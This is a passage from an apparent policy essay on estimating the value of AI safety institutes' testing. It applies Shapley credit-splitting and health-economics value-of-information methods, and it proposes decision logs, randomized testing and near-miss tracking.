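Leaving catastrophes out would be wrong too, since preventing them is one of the main reasons to have an institute. A reasonable compromise is to give the total with and without them, and to include a catastrophe only if somebody can name the decision that would make it less likely and who would make that decision.

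Dividing credit between institutions is harder. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are working together on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Suppose AISI alone would prevent £2 million of harm, the NCSC alone £3 million, and the two together £10 million. Without AISI the total would fall by £7 million, and without the NCSC it would fall by £8 million. Both figures are correct, but the two bodies can't both claim them in their annual reports, because they add up to £15 million, more than the £10 million of harm prevented.

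The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by giving each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. AISI adds £2 million if it joins first and £7 million if it joins second, so its share is £4.5 million, and the NCSC's is £5.5 million. These shares sum to the £10 million total, but a minister thinking of closing AISI should use the £7 million, because that is what the country would lose.

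Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an AI testing and assurance industry that grew up around AISI and the 2023 summit, providing 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Many of those people would have had other good jobs, and companies would have wanted their AI systems tested anyway, so only part of this benefit can be credited to AISI. The article also calls AISI "highly effective", but it cites only outputs as evidence, and the formula requires the difference those outputs made.

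### How health economists do it

Health services face a similar problem when they must decide whether to pay for a treatment whose effects are still uncertain. They can choose the treatment that looks best today and separately use value-of-information analysis to work out whether another trial would be worth its cost.

Analysts first build a model of the disease and give each uncertain input, such as a drug's effect, a range of plausible values with probabilities. A computer draws thousands of complete sets of inputs and calculates every treatment's net benefit for each set. Net benefit is the health gained, converted into money at a fixed rate per year of good health, minus the cost. The analysts use these figures to calculate the expected value of perfect information per patient, as in the hardening example. They then multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment could change to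 find the most that research could be worth.

Paul Tappenden and colleagues estimated the value of information about multiple sclerosis drugs in "Methods for Expected Value of Information Analysis in Complex Health Economic Models" (2004). Perfect information was worth £8,855 per patient, or about £86 million over ten years, if the drugs' effects were independent. If the effects were perfectly correlated, it was worth £4,271 per patient, or about £42 million, because learning about the drugs would then do less to help doctors choose between them. A research program costing £100 million could not have been worthwhile under either assumption, but one costing £5 million might have been, depending on how much of the uncertainty it removed.

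The analysis also pointed to the most useful subjects for research: the drugs' long-term effect on the disease, how many patients stop taking them, and how disability affects quality of life and the cost of care.

In "Effect of a US National Institutes of Health Programme of Clinical Trials on Public Health and Costs" (2006), Claiborne Johnston and colleagues looked back at 28 completed trials of treatments for neurological disease, which together had cost $335 million. Only six led to measurable improvements in health, yet the estimated net benefit of the whole program over ten years was $15.2 billion. If AI testing is similar, a few findings may produce nearly all of an institute's value, and averaging a handful of ordinary findings could badly underestimate that value.

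AI institutes could borrow much from this practice. They would represent their uncertainty more honestly by giving ranges instead of single guesses. If a test costs more than the ceiling on the value of its information, an institute can reject it without estimating how accurate it is. Calculating the ceiling for each uncertain input would also help an institute choose between, say, testing models' hacking skills and studying whether developers' safeguards last.

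Health economists have also had to account for doctors who don't change their practice when the evidence changes. Elisabeth Fenwick, Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher, in "The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information" (2008), separated the benefit of learning more from the benefit of getting people to use what is already known. In the hardening example, the comparison between better tests and higher uptake uses the same distinction.

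The numbers are much harder to get for AI. A health service treats thousands of patients with the same disease, so analysts can estimate many of their inputs from trials and medical records. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A drug's effect on the body also stays much the same for ten years, whereas an attacker might read an institute's findings and adapt. A health service usually has an identifiable body that decides what to pay for and a standard way of valuing health, but an AI finding may go to a developer, a minister and a foreign government, who value its consequences differently and may each wait for the others to act.

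### What governments have evaluated

No public estimate of this kind seems to exist for either institute. The British government has at least commissioned a study of AISI's first two years, with findings due by early 2026, according to DSIT's evaluation strategy (2025). The study was to cover how well the organization had matured and its early effect on AI safety worldwide, for example through research and international consensus. The description doesn't mention putting a value on better decisions.

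The strategy acknowledges that science and technology programs often have small samples and no obvious comparison group, that their benefits may take years to appear, and that their effects are indirect and hard to attribute. For some research funds, DSIT has instead judged value for money by setting explicit criteria and scoring the evidence against them. This method would be a workable second best for AISI if one criterion was whether anybody had made a different decision because of its information.

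DSIT's routine measures are less helpful. The department places AISI's work under the outcome "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content or behavior online. That share was 66 percent in the summer of 2025, and the value of AISI's work could change greatly without affecting it.

Auditors have not assessed whether the institutes' findings improve decisions. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) listed three forthcoming studies, on research infrastructure, regulation for growth and severe space weather. The US GAO has catalogued 94 AI-related requirements with government-wide implications, but this catalogue does not assess how CAISI's findings affect decisions.

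The Transformer article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in the government's decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. So w − n was probably close to zero for three of the most important American decisions about AI models in 2026. This may be due more to CAISI's place in the administration than to its tests. If so, better access to officials would raise the centre's value at little cost.

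An evaluation of an institute is also information, so the same method can show whether it is worth buying. Suppose ministers think there is a 70 percent chance that AISI's work is worth £120 million a year and a 30 percent chance that it is worth £20 million. The expected value is £90 million, which is more than AISI's £66 million budget, so they keep it. A perfect evaluation would let them avoid a net loss of £46 million in the bad case, which makes it worth 0.3 × 46 = £13.8 million a year. DSIT expects evaluations to cost roughly 1 to 10 percent of a program's budget, or £0.66 million to £6.6 million for AISI. Even a mediocre evaluation could be worth £0.66 million, but only if ministers would act on a bad result.

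### Records that would help

The easiest way to improve these estimates would be for an institute to keep a log of its findings. For each one, it would record the decision the finding was meant to inform, who would make that decision and by when, and whether anyone else had already reported the same thing. Someone would later note what happened. Listing all the decisions that follow from one finding in a single entry would make double counting easier to spot. The log could stay confidential, with an auditor publishing the totals.

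If users write down their plans before a test, an institute can also calculate uptake, the share of justified changes that users actually make. Suppose officials record plans for 40 decisions and would act the same way in 28 of them whatever the result. The findings can then improve at most 12 decisions. If the results justify a change in five of those and officials make it in three, uptake is 60 percent, although only three of the 40 decisions changed. Officials may be reluctant to commit themselves on paper, or may overstate their willingness to change course, so checking what they later did is as important as recording their plans.

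Periods with and without access can be compared, but short periods without access provide little evidence. Suppose developers release three models during an interruption like the 17-day one in 2026, and that users find an average of two serious weaknesses in each new model when the institute has access. If the institute's absence raises the average to three, users will find about nine weaknesses instead of six. But even if its absence made no difference, they would find nine or more by chance about 15 percent of the time. With 12 models, they would find about 36 instead of 24, and if the absence made no difference, they would find 36 or more only about 1 percent of the time.

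An institute could make a fairer comparison without losing any access. Its testers rarely have time to examine every safeguard before a launch. When two safeguards look equally important, the testers could toss a coin to decide which to test first, then see how many weaknesses the developer's team finds by itself in the other. After a few dozen tosses, the institute would have a reasonable estimate of what its testing adds.

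Catastrophes are too rare to measure in this way, but near misses may be common enough. The Cabinet Office announced in October that the government would look at how people could identify and report them. If near misses average 200 a year and better decisions reduce them by a fifth, to 160, the fall would be hard to explain by chance. The same proportional reduction in the frequency of a once-a-decade disaster would take centuries to detect. Officials would have to watch for changes in reporting, because a good new reporting scheme will at first make near misses look more common.
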